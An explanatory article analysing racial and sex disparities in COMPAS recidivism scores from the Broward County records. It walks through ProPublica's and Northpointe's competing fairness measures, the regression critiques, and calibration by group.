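# Race and Sex Disparities in COMPAS Recidivism Scores, and What Ranking-Based Fairness Measures Show

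## How COMPAS scores defendants and what the Broward County records contain

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is commercial software that American courts, jails, prisons and probation offices use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Northpointe, a company now called Equivant, first developed it in 1998. Each person assessed receives several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of any new offence and one for the risk of a new violent offence.

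In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that among defendants with no new charge, Black defendants had been labelled higher risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, rejected the analysis and defended the test's accuracy. ProPublica released its data, and researchers have since used the Broward records to test competing definitions of fairness. The records can also be used to compare women and men, though this comparison has drawn less attention.

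### Where agencies use COMPAS

COMPAS is a family of questionnaires and scales, and each agency chooses which to use. equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) lists versions for pretrial services, jails, probation, prisons, parole and community corrections.

COMPAS is still in use. Severson's draft report from January 2026, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, covers a New Mexico jail where staff give the assessment within 72 hours of admission. The jail uses the result to assign housing, so the relevant outcome is misconduct in custody rather than reoffending. In its report for fiscal year 2025, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections describes using COMPAS from intake onward to assess the risk of reoffending and to plan programmes and supervision.

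The Broward County sheriff's office began using COMPAS in May 2008. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, a study Florida State University researchers completed in 2010, describes the process. About sixteen staff members interviewed people at the main jail, usually before the first court appearance, and spent around twenty minutes on each case, including the records check. The court then had the scores when it decided whether to release the person before trial, but the researchers could not determine how heavily the judge relied on them. Some people never got a score, including those who refused the interview, those likely to post a very low bond, and some women whom deputies took to a separate jail.

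The scores also guided supervision after release. Defendants whose combined score across three scales was 5 or lower reported in person every other month. A combined score of 8 or more led to a recommendation for electronic monitoring.

### From questionnaire to decile score

Severson counts 137 questions in the full COMPAS instrument. The Florida State researchers estimate that about a third of the information comes from official records, a third from a scripted interview and a third from questions that people answer about themselves. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) prints the items. Staff record the person's number of arrests and probation sentences. They also ask how often the person moved in the past year, how many of the person's friends have been arrested, and whether the person agrees with statements such as "I have a short temper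 and can get angry quickly."

Most of these items are used in scales that describe a person's needs, such as housing or drug treatment, and make no predictions. The two recidivism scales use a smaller set of items.

- **General recidivism.** Northpointe describes the main factors as prior criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. Its list of components is a little different: a criminal involvement scale (arrests and past sentences), a scale of work and education problems, and some drug items. The company built the scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment.
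- **Violent recidivism.** Northpointe gives the form of this equation in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). The score is a weighted sum of five quantities:

  raw score = −w₁ × (current age) − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃ × (history of violence) + w₄ × (work and education problems) + w₅ × (history of noncompliance)

Each weight w reflects how strongly that factor was associated with new violent offences in Northpointe's own data. The company has not released the weights, so outsiders cannot recompute anyone's score. The two age terms have minus signs, so being older, either now or at first arrest, lowers the score substantially. Northpointe gives the example of a 51-year-old man, first arrested at 33, whose history of violence falls in the top tenth. His violent recidivism score is 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, it would be 8.

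The weighted sum is a raw score, which means little on its own. For general recidivism, raw scores in Northpointe's reference data run from −2.84 to 1.87. The software converts a raw score into a decile score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the raw scores of a norm group, a sample of people whom agencies had already assessed. Northpointe sorts the norm group from lowest to highest raw score and divides it into ten parts of roughly equal size. A new person's decile score is the number of the part into which their raw score falls.

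The cut-points for general recidivism in the composite norm group, which has 7,381 members, are these:

| Decile score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score in the decile | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

A defendant with a raw score of −0.3 falls in the fifth decile and so gets a 5. A raw score of 0.3 yields an 8.

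A decile score is therefore a rank, not a probability. A 4 means that about 30 percent of the norm group looked less risky and 60 percent more risky, not that the defendant has a 40 percent chance of reoffending. If the norm group is unusually dangerous, someone with a low decile could still have a high chance of committing a new crime. Agencies can choose their norm group. The draft *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups* reports that Northpointe compared more than 21,000 assessments from Wisconsin's corrections department with the COMPAS norm group to choose the best comparison group for the state's future assessments.

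COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. For its main analysis, ProPublica merged medium and high into one higher-risk category, covering everyone who scored 5 or above, because Northpointe tells practitioners that both draw more interest from supervising agencies than low scores do. By construction, this category covers about six tenths of the norm group, including people whom Northpointe regards as close to average. Its cutoff also differs from the one Broward used in 2010, when defendants with a combined score of 6 or above received tighter supervision.

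### Race and sex in the score

Northpointe lists neither race nor sex among the components of the two recidivism scales. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courtroom risk tools, says the same of such tools generally. It adds that they typically do use age, and that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants. Average scores can therefore differ by race even when the formula does not include race.

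Sex can affect a defendant's decile score through the choice of norm group. By 2012 Northpointe offered four male and four female norm groups, and by default it compared defendants with others of the same sex. Under that setting, a man and a woman with identical raw scores can receive different deciles. In a 2016 challenge to COMPAS, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider the tool at sentencing even though it takes gender into account, as long as it does not determine the sentence's severity, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016).

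Broward County seems to have scored men and women on the same scale. The Florida State researchers wrote in 2010 that the sheriff's office used COMPAS without separate calibrations for men and women, and ProPublica reported that the county did not use the custom test for women that Northpointe sold. Neither source names the norm group used for the scores that ProPublica later obtained, so a little doubt remains.

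### How ProPublica built the Broward data

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the reporters' method. They used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters discarded assessments from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people.

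The score file did not record what happened to defendants after they were scored, so the reporters downloaded around 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, covering the period up to 1 April 2016, and added jail and prison records. They matched scores to court records by first name, last name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases at random and found wrong matches in 3.75 percent. To identify the case that had led to each assessment, they looked for an arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment.

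ProPublica counted a person as a reoffender if, within two years, they were charged with a new crime committed after the one that led to the assessment. Traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date did not count. For violent recidivism, the reporters used the FBI's list of violent crimes: murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault. The records show charges, so they leave out any crime that never led to one.

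ProPublica drew several samples from these records, and published figures differ slightly depending on which one an analyst picks up.

| Sample | Who is in it | ProPublica's use |
|---|---|---|
| 6,172 people | Two-year outcome known, and details of the original case available | Score distributions and regressions |
| 7,214 people | Two-year outcome known | Error rates and predictive values |
| 10,314 people | Follow-up of any length | Survival analysis |

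The survival sample is the largest because survival analysis, a method for data on the time until an event, can include people with short follow-up. ProPublica measured each person's time from the day of the score until a new offence or 1 April 2016, excluding time in custody. The two-year samples require longer follow-up, and someone assessed in December 2014 had at most sixteen months. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error in how ProPublica assembled the two-year data.

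Most fairness studies start from the file of 7,214 defendants. It has one row per defendant and 53 columns, including the score, age, sex and race. Anyone can download it and recompute the results, as Allen Downey does in the teaching notebook *Predicting Crime*.

The sample of 6,172 defendants contains 4,997 men and 1,175 women, so estimates for women are based on fewer people. Of the full sample, 3,175 defendants are Black and 2,103 are white.

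The groups also differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group recorded as reoffending. The overall rate in the file of 7,214 people is 45 percent. It is 51 percent among Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39 percent among white defendants (966 of 2,454). The rate is 47 percent for men and 36 percent for women, a gap nearly as wide as the one between Black and white defendants.

### Error rates and predictive values

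Nearly every number in the COMPAS dispute comes from a table with two rows and two columns. This is ProPublica's table for all 7,214 defendants, with totals added:

| | Low-risk label (1–4) | Higher-risk label (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 2,681 | 1,282 | 3,963 |
| Reoffended | 1,216 | 2,035 | 3,251 |
| Total | 3,897 | 3,317 | 7,214 |

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" come from medical testing, where a positive result means the test detected the disease. Here the positive case is a person who reoffends, and a higher score always means higher risk. A false positive is a person labeled higher-risk who did not reoffend, and a false negative is a person labeled low-risk who did.

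The rows of the table group people by what they went on to do. An error rate is the share of people in a row who had the wrong label.

- The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders with the higher-risk label: 1,282 / 3,963 = 32.3 percent.
- The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of reoffenders with the low-risk label: 1,216 / 3,251 = 37.4 percent. Its complement, 62.6 percent, is the **true positive rate** (TPR).

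Predictive values follow the columns. They start from the label and give the share of people for whom it turned out right.

- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of those with the higher-risk label who reoffended: 2,035 / 3,317 = 61.4 percent.
- The **negative predictive value** (NPV) is the share of those with the low-risk label who did not: 2,681 / 3,897 = 68.8 percent.

Both calculations count the same 1,282 people, who got the higher-risk label but did not reoffend. They are 32 percent of everyone who did not reoffend and 39 percent of everyone with the higher-risk label. A defendant who knows he will not reoffend might care most about the first figure, since it gives the chance that someone like him gets the higher-risk label anyway. The second is more useful to a judge, who sees the score but does not know whether the defendant will reoffend.

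Positive predictive value is easy to confuse with overall accuracy. ProPublica wrote that the score correctly predicted recidivism 61 percent of the time, which is the positive predictive value. Overall accuracy, the share of all 7,214 people whose label matched their outcome, is 65 percent. Labelling every defendant low risk would be 55 percent accurate, because 55 percent did not reoffend.

Analysts can test fairness by computing each measure separately for two groups and comparing the results. Error rate balance holds if the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Predictive parity holds if they have equal predictive values at the chosen cut-off.

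Calibration is similar to predictive parity but is checked at each score instead of at a single cut-off. A tool that outputs probabilities is calibrated if, for example, about 10 percent of the people given a 10 percent chance of reoffending do reoffend. COMPAS deciles are ranks, so they give no probability to check, but reoffending rates at each score can still be compared across groups. Calibration by group holds if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. For example, women who score 7 would be as likely to face a new charge as men who score 7.

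### The ROC curve and AUC

All the rates above depend on treating scores of 5 and above as higher risk. Raising the cut-off to 8 would give fewer non-reoffenders the higher-risk label but would also miss more reoffenders. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis for every possible cut-off. Both rates fall from 100 percent at a cut-off of 1, where everyone gets the label, to zero at a cut-off above 10, where no one does. ProPublica's cut-off gives the point (32.3, 62.6). An uninformative score would produce a diagonal line from (0, 0) to (100, 100), and a better score's curve rises further above that line.

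The area under this curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every reoffender has a higher score than every non-reoffender.

The table is enough to work out an example, if one treats the two labels as a score with only two values. Pairing each of the 3,251 reoffenders with each of the 3,963 non-reoffenders gives about 12.9 million pairs:

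| Outcome of the pair | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffender has the higher label | 2,035 × 2,681 | 42.3% |
| Both have the same label | 2,035 × 1,282 + 1,216 × 2,681 | 45.6% |
| Non-reoffender has the higher label | 1,216 × 1,282 | 12.1% |

The AUC is the 42.3 percent of pairs ranked correctly plus half of the 45.6 percent that are tied, or about 0.65. Nearly half the pairs are tied because there are only two labels. The ten decile scores separate many of those pairs. ProPublica saw this effect in its survival analysis when it computed concordance, which applies the same pair comparison to data on the time until an event. Concordance rose from 63.6 percent with the labels low, medium and high to 66.4 percent with all ten deciles.

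Figures in this range are typical for the field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Northpointe reports AUCs from 0.65 to 0.74 across seven studies in Michigan, New York and California. It describes 0.65 to 0.69 as modest to moderate accuracy and 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every defendant's raw score rose by the same amount, the order and the AUC would not change, but many more people would score above the cut-off and be labeled higher-risk. A tool with a good AUC can therefore have almost any false positive rate, depending on where an agency sets the cut-off.

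## Black and white defendants: unequal error rates, similar predictive values

Across all 7,214 defendants in ProPublica's file, the false positive rate is 32 percent and the false negative rate is 37 percent. Neither figure describes Black or white defendants well. ProPublica made a separate table for each group, combined here:

| | Black, low-risk label | Black, higher-risk label | White, low-risk label | White, higher-risk label |
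|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| Reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

These counts give the error rates and predictive values:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |
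| Negative predictive value | 990 / 1,522 = 65.0% | 1,139 / 1,600 = 71.2% |

Of the Black defendants who went two years without a new charge, 45 percent had the higher-risk label, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Among defendants who faced a new charge, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have had the low-risk label. The predictive values are much closer. About six in ten defendants with the higher-risk label faced a new charge, whether they were Black or white.

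ProPublica took this method from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army. Whiteacre studied 532 men in a work-release programme and found that another risk tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, wrongly classified 42.7 percent of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of white men.

The gap in Broward does not depend on counting medium scores as higher risk. When ProPublica raised the cut-off to 8, the false positive rates fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, so the ratio grew from about two to about three. The violent recidivism score had a similar gap, with false positive rates of 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, and false negative rates of 38 and 63 percent. It was also a weak predictor for both groups, as only 21 percent of Black defendants and 17 percent of white defendants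 labeled higher risk for violence had a new violent charge.

### Northpointe's reply

In July 2016, three Northpointe researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, published a reply that compared defendants with the same label instead of the same outcome. Among those labeled higher-risk, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants did not reoffend, so the label was wrong slightly more often for white defendants. Among those labeled low-risk, 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants reoffended. The company concluded that COMPAS had achieved predictive parity.

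Northpointe called these shares "target population errors", and called the false positive and false negative rates "model errors". It preferred the target population errors because a judge knows the defendant's label when making a decision, so the share of people with that label who reoffend applies directly. The false positive rate describes people who will not reoffend, and a judge who could identify them would not need the score. Northpointe therefore dismissed the error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", a phrase ProPublica quoted in its response.

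This argument is good for a single decision but weaker for a county deciding whether to adopt the tool, because the county can use past records to estimate how many Black and white defendants would get the higher-risk label but not reoffend.

Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring the higher base rate of reoffending among Black defendants. A score that tracks risk will place a larger share of the higher-rate group above any cut-off, including a larger share of those who do not reoffend. The company described the unequal error rates as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. Researchers have since proved that, when base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive values. Northpointe added that the score ranked defendants about equally well within each race.

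The predictive values are close but not equal. Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants with the same label, by four percentage points among those labeled higher-risk and six among those labeled low-risk. If those gaps reflect bias, the labels overstated the risk of white defendants relative to Black defendants, which is the reverse of ProPublica's complaint.

### The criminologists' test for bias

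In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers with no stated tie to the company, reached a similar conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They wrote that they endorsed neither COMPAS nor the use of risk scores at sentencing. They worried that ProPublica's story would turn policymakers against risk tools in general, which they believed predict better than unaided professional judgement and could help reduce imprisonment.

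Their main objection was that ProPublica had not used the accepted test for bias. Psychologists evaluate exams and aptitude tests using the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish. Under this framework, a test is biased if the same score goes with different average outcomes in different groups. A difference in the groups' average scores is not bias in itself. To check for bias, an analyst fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the score, then checks whether the groups' lines differ in slope or starting height (the intercept).

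Flores and colleagues applied the test to the 5,278 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's smaller two-year sample. The share arrested again rose with the COMPAS category in much the same way for both races:

| COMPAS category | Black defendants who reoffended | White defendants who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 35% | 29% |
| Medium (5–7) | 56% | 53% |
| High (8–10) | 75% | 73% |

In a regression with only age, sex and race, Black defendants' odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times those of white defendants. Adding the decile score lowered this ratio to 1.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. The slope relating the score to new arrests did not differ by race either. For violent offences, adding the score lowered the ratio from 1.57 to 1.24, which was also not statistically distinguishable from 1.

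The researchers concluded that a given score means roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. The table supports this for the medium and high categories, but less well for the low one. The regressions also hold age and sex constant, so they test whether race helps predict reoffending once score, age and sex are known. Their results apply less directly to an official who looks only at the score.

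Some of their other criticisms are weaker. They objected that Northpointe had built the recidivism scales for people under supervision after conviction, whereas ProPublica studied defendants awaiting trial. But Broward County was using the scales on defendants awaiting trial, so the complaint applies to the county at least as much as to ProPublica. They also said that splitting the tool's three risk levels into two groups creates a false dichotomy, and that analysts should try both possible splits. When they counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the false positive rates were 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 62 and 80 percent. This split produced fewer false positives for both races, but the imbalance between them remained.

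Flores and colleagues had a stronger case against ProPublica's survival analysis. In that analysis, white defendants in the high category reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of white defendants in the low category, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently by race, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Flores and colleagues argued that a sample of more than 10,000 people called for a much stricter threshold, such as 0.001. The smaller ratio for Black defendants also seems to have a benign explanation. Black defendants in the low category reoffended at about 1.3 times the rate of white defendants in that category, and this higher baseline lowered the ratio.

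### ProPublica's answer

ProPublica accepted that more Black defendants should be expected in the higher-risk group, given their higher rate of new arrests, but argued that COMPAS had still flagged too many Black defendants and too few white ones. The tool put 59 percent of Black defendants in the higher-risk group, although only 51 percent of all Black defendants reoffended. It put 35 percent of white defendants in that group, although 39 percent of all white defendants reoffended.

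That comparison depends on the cut-off. In the sample that Flores and colleagues used, a cut-off of 8 flags 27 percent of Black defendants and 11 percent of white defendants, well below the share of either group that reoffended. Deciles are ranks, so the number of people scoring 5 or more need not match the number who will reoffend. The error rates differ between the groups at either cut-off, so this dependence weakens ProPublica's explanation of the gap more than its evidence that a gap exists.

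ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also used likelihood ratios to answer the charge about base rates. The positive likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Multiplying a group's odds of reoffending by this ratio gives the odds for those members who have the higher-risk label. The ratio is 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, from which ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table contradicts that, because the two groups start from different odds:

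- Black defendants: (1,901 / 1,795) × 1.61 = 1.70, or a 63 percent chance
- White defendants: (966 / 1,488) × 2.23 = 1.45, or a 59 percent chance

The label raises the odds more for white defendants, who still end up slightly less likely to reoffend.

ProPublica's main response also contained an error. It said that 45 percent of Black "higher risk defendants" were misclassified, but the correct figure is 37 percent. The 45 percent figure is the share of Black non-reoffenders who were labeled higher risk, and the two sides were arguing over the distinction between these two rates.

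### "45 percent more likely"

The error rates leave open whether Black and white defendants who were otherwise alike got different scores. To find out, ProPublica ran a logistic regression, a standard method for modelling the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome was whether a defendant scored 5 or more. The inputs were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years. In part, the fitted equation reads:

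log-odds of a higher score = −1.526 + 0.477 × (Black) + 0.269 × (number of priors) + 0.686 × (reoffended) + …

The constant, −1.526, is the log-odds of a higher score for a white man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later offence. His chance of a higher score is therefore 17.9 percent. For a Black man with the same record, the log-odds are −1.049 and the chance is 25.9 percent, 1.45 times as high. The "45 percent" in ProPublica's "Machine Bias" comes from this ratio. The same calculation for the violent score gives 77 percent.

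The figure therefore applies to one type of defendant. With five prior offences, the same equation gives the white man a 45 percent chance of a higher score and the Black man a 57 percent chance, so the Black man is only 26 percent more likely to get one.

Northpointe and the criminologists both objected to the "reoffended" term. A validation study normally predicts later offences from the score. ProPublica used later offences to predict the score, which Northpointe called a misspecified "reverse" regression. Flores and colleagues pointed out that the score comes before the offence, and suggested that the journalists had confused their independent and dependent variables. ProPublica replied that it was testing whether race was associated with higher scores among similar people, not trying to predict reoffending. It had found a gap even before adding later offences as a further check.

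It is legitimate in principle to use a later event to describe who had received high scores, as false positive rates also do. But controlling for reoffending does not fully control for risk. The regression treats two people as alike if neither reoffended, even if one had a 10 percent chance of doing so and the other had a 50 percent chance, and an accurate score would be higher for the second person. If the Black defendants in the sample had on average more of the risk factors that COMPAS counts but ProPublica had no data on, such as trouble finding work, the resulting gap in scores would appear in the regression as an effect of race.

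### What the age curve does to the regression

Age raises a similar problem, but in this case the missing information can be partly recovered. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula from the Broward data. Northpointe's guide describes the raw score as a weighted sum in which age has a constant weight. If that were right, each extra year would lower the score by the same amount at 20 as at 50.

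To test this, they plotted everyone's raw score against age and looked at the lowest scores at each age. These should belong to people with no criminal history whose first arrest was the current one, and who have the lowest possible value on every other component. For such people nothing but age should affect the score, so the lower edge of the plot should be a straight line. It turned out to be a curve. Rudin and colleagues approximated it for the general recidivism score with three straight pieces:

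| Age | Change in raw score per extra year |
|---|---|
| Up to about 33 | −0.056 |
| About 33 to 50 | −0.032 |
| Over 50 | −0.021 |

ProPublica's regression sorted defendants into three age bands, under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45, and treated everyone in a band as the same age. An early version of the paper incorrectly said that the regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. On the reconstructed curve, the raw score falls by about 0.8 points between ages 25 and 45. This is a large drop, about the same as the gap between the top of the fourth decile and the top of the eighth in Northpointe's composite norm group.

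Black defendants tend to be younger than white defendants. If this is also true within ProPublica's age bands, some of the regression's race effect is due to age. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the raw scores. They found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history, and they called ProPublica's conclusion invalid.

Their reconstruction rests on assumptions that only Northpointe could confirm. The formula must be a sum of separate terms, and the data must include, at most ages, at least one person with the lowest possible value on every component. The researchers lacked all twelve questionnaire items on work and education and all ten on substance abuse, so they could only partly check this. Northpointe answered that the equation in its guide was an informal description for practitioners, and that variable transformations were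 beyond the guide's scope. In a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), the researchers took this as a sign that the company may transform age nonlinearly.

The age argument makes the 45 percent figure unreliable as an estimate of the effect of race, though the correct figure may not be zero. The argument does not change the false positive and false negative rates, which are calculated from simple counts. But age may help explain those rates. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

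### Hispanic defendants

In ProPublica's regression, Hispanic defendants were less likely than similar white defendants to score 5 or more. *The Biased Algorithm* (Hamilton, 2019) compared Hispanic defendants with all others in the Broward samples of 6,172 people for general recidivism and 4,020 for violent recidivism. Hispanic defendants had lower average scores, and their reoffending rates were 20 percent lower for any offence and 41 percent lower for violent offences.

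The score was less informative about Hispanic defendants. In the high category, 57 percent of them reoffended, compared with 75 percent of everyone else. Hispanic defendants in the high category reoffended at a rate barely above that of Hispanic defendants in the medium category. The average scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders differed by only about one decile among Hispanic defendants, compared with at least two among non-Hispanic defendants.

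Hamilton also applied the slope and intercept test that Flores and colleagues had used for Black and white defendants to Hispanic defendants, and COMPAS failed. For general recidivism, the slope was significantly flatter for Hispanic defendants (p = 0.015), meaning that a higher score corresponded to a smaller increase in risk. For violent recidivism, the slopes did not differ significantly but the intercepts did (p = 0.04), so the score overpredicted violence by Hispanic defendants. The results were substantially the same after controlling for age, sex and prior charges.

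Hamilton argues that there is no need here to choose between ProPublica's kind of measure and Northpointe's, because COMPAS had both a lower true positive rate and a lower positive predictive value for Hispanic defendants. The lower true positive rate is a failure of prediction, but it means that Hispanic reoffenders more often got the lenient label. At a cut-off of 8, only 14 percent of them were labelled higher-risk, less than half the rate for others. COMPAS was also modestly better at giving low scores to Hispanic non-reoffenders. The lower predictive value, however, disadvantaged Hispanic defendants, because those with a high score faced its consequences with less justification.

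More than half of the comparison group is Black, but the gap with Hispanic defendants does not come only from the Black defendants, because Flores and colleagues found that 73 percent of white defendants in the high category reoffended. The small number of Hispanic defendants is a bigger problem. They are only some of the 894 people, out of 6,172, who are neither Black nor white. In the violent recidivism data, the Hispanic reoffending rate falls to zero at decile 7, rises at 8 and 9, and returns to zero at 10, which looks more like noise than a property of the score. Hamilton notes that all the data come from one county and lack information on pretrial supervision, which could affect reoffending. Hamilton also suggests cultural differences as the likely cause of the results but does not test this.

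### A causal re-analysis

Most of these studies measure associations. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used causal inference, which estimates what would change if one factor were different and others stayed the same. Using the data ProPublica released, they tried to separate bias already in the records from bias that a predictive model adds. They report both kinds of bias, finding that race causes higher risk scores rather than only correlating with them, and that regression models "such as COMPAS" amplify the bias in the data.

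They then imposed fairness constraints, rules that limit how much a model's predictions may differ between groups. Critics say such constraints endanger the public by making predictions less accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this objection treats predicting rearrest as the right test of accuracy. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a constraint can make a model worse at predicting arrests but no worse, or even better, at predicting crime. They answer Northpointe's base-rate argument the same way, because the data record arrests rather than offenses.

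If "race causes higher scores" includes effects that run through employment, schooling or past arrests, Northpointe could accept the claim and still say that the score measures risk correctly. If it means a direct effect with those factors held constant, testing it requires the questionnaire answers on work, education and drugs, which the public Broward file does not contain. The article also calls that file the COMPAS "training dataset", but COMPAS predates the assessments in the file by about fifteen years. A model fitted to these records can show how such methods behave, but it is a stand-in for COMPAS.

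### Shared facts, different questions

ProPublica and Northpointe used the same records and agree on most of the basic numbers. In those records, Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants. Defendants labeled higher-risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups, but among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely to have that label. ProPublica reported the similar predictive values in its original analysis, and Northpointe explained the unequal error rates instead of denying them. The two sides disagree, however, about the result of the regression.

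Northpointe and ProPublica otherwise disagree about which defendants to compare. Northpointe compares the chances of reoffending among Black and white defendants with the same label, while ProPublica compares the chances of getting the higher-risk label among those who will not reoffend.

In an August 2016 exchange on GitHub, Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, argued that agencies act on thresholds, so what matters is who lands above the threshold without going on to reoffend. A user named abegong (2016) replied that the two sides were talking past each other. Statisticians call a prediction biased if it is wrong on average, abegong wrote, and unequal false positive rates do not show that. abegong asked whether ProPublica was claiming that COMPAS was biased in this sense or that it was unfair without being biased. Larson referred abegong to the published articles. In one of them,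 the statistician Andrew Gelman said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but still biased from the defendant's.

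## Women and men: similar error rates, unequal predictive values

ProPublica's 2016 analysis was mostly about race, but it also briefly compared women and men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men with the same rating. The reporters warned that officials reading the scores might overlook this difference.

Allen Downey later repeated the full comparison for sex in Elements of Data Science's *Fairness by Gender*, a teaching notebook that uses the file of 7,214 defendants and ProPublica's cut-off of 5:

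| | Women, low-risk label | Women, higher-risk label | Men, low-risk label | Men, higher-risk label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 609 | 288 | 2,072 | 994 |
| Reoffended | 195 | 303 | 1,021 | 1,732 |

These counts give the following rates:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 288 / 897 = 32.1% | 994 / 3,066 = 32.4% |
| False negative rate | 195 / 498 = 39.2% | 1,021 / 2,753 = 37.1% |
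| Positive predictive value | 303 / 591 = 51.3% | 1,732 / 2,726 = 63.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 609 / 804 = 75.7% | 2,072 / 3,093 = 67.0% |

The pattern for sex is nearly the reverse of the pattern for race. Black and white defendants' false positive rates differed by 21 percentage points, and their positive predictive values by 4 points. Women's and men's false positive rates differed by 0.3 points, and their positive predictive values by 12 points.

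The file contains only 1,395 women, but chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. The margin of error is about 3.5 points for the gap in false positive rates and about 5 points for the gap in false negative rates, so neither gap is distinguishable from zero. The 95 percent interval is 8 to 17 points for the gap in positive predictive value and 5 to 12 points for the gap in negative predictive value. ProPublica's 47.5 percent for women is lower than Downey's 51.3 percent, but the two estimates use different samples, and the file used for Downey's estimate contains the processing error that Barenstein found. The gap between women and men is similar in both estimates.

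Of the women labeled higher-risk, 51 percent faced a new charge, only slightly above the rate for all men in the file (47 percent).

The label itself is about equally informative for both sexes. Its positive likelihood ratio is 1.90 for women and 1.94 for men. The predictive values differ because women start from lower odds of reoffending:

- Women: (498 / 897) × 1.90 = 1.05, or a 51 percent chance
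- Men: (2,753 / 3,066) × 1.94 = 1.74, or a 64 percent chance

These results complicate the arguments of both sides in the 2016 dispute. If unequal error rates make COMPAS unfair to Black defendants, then its nearly equal error rates for women and men are evidence that it treats the sexes fairly. Northpointe defended the tool by comparing reoffending rates among people with the same label. By that standard, COMPAS overstates women's risk relative to men's, because women reoffended less often than men under either label. These gaps are larger than the racial gaps Northpointe had to explain. The company can reply that it sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

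### Calibration by sex

Downey infers from the unequal predictive values that COMPAS is not calibrated for women and men, but this does not strictly follow. The higher-risk label covers scores from 5 to 10. If most labelled women scored 5 or 6 and most labelled men scored 9 or 10, the labelled men would reoffend more often even if each score corresponded to the same reoffending rate for both sexes.

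Downey also tests calibration by plotting the share of women and men with a new charge at each decile score. The women's share is lower than the men's at all ten scores, although the individual values are uncertain at scores of 5 or more, which only 591 women received, about 100 per score on average.

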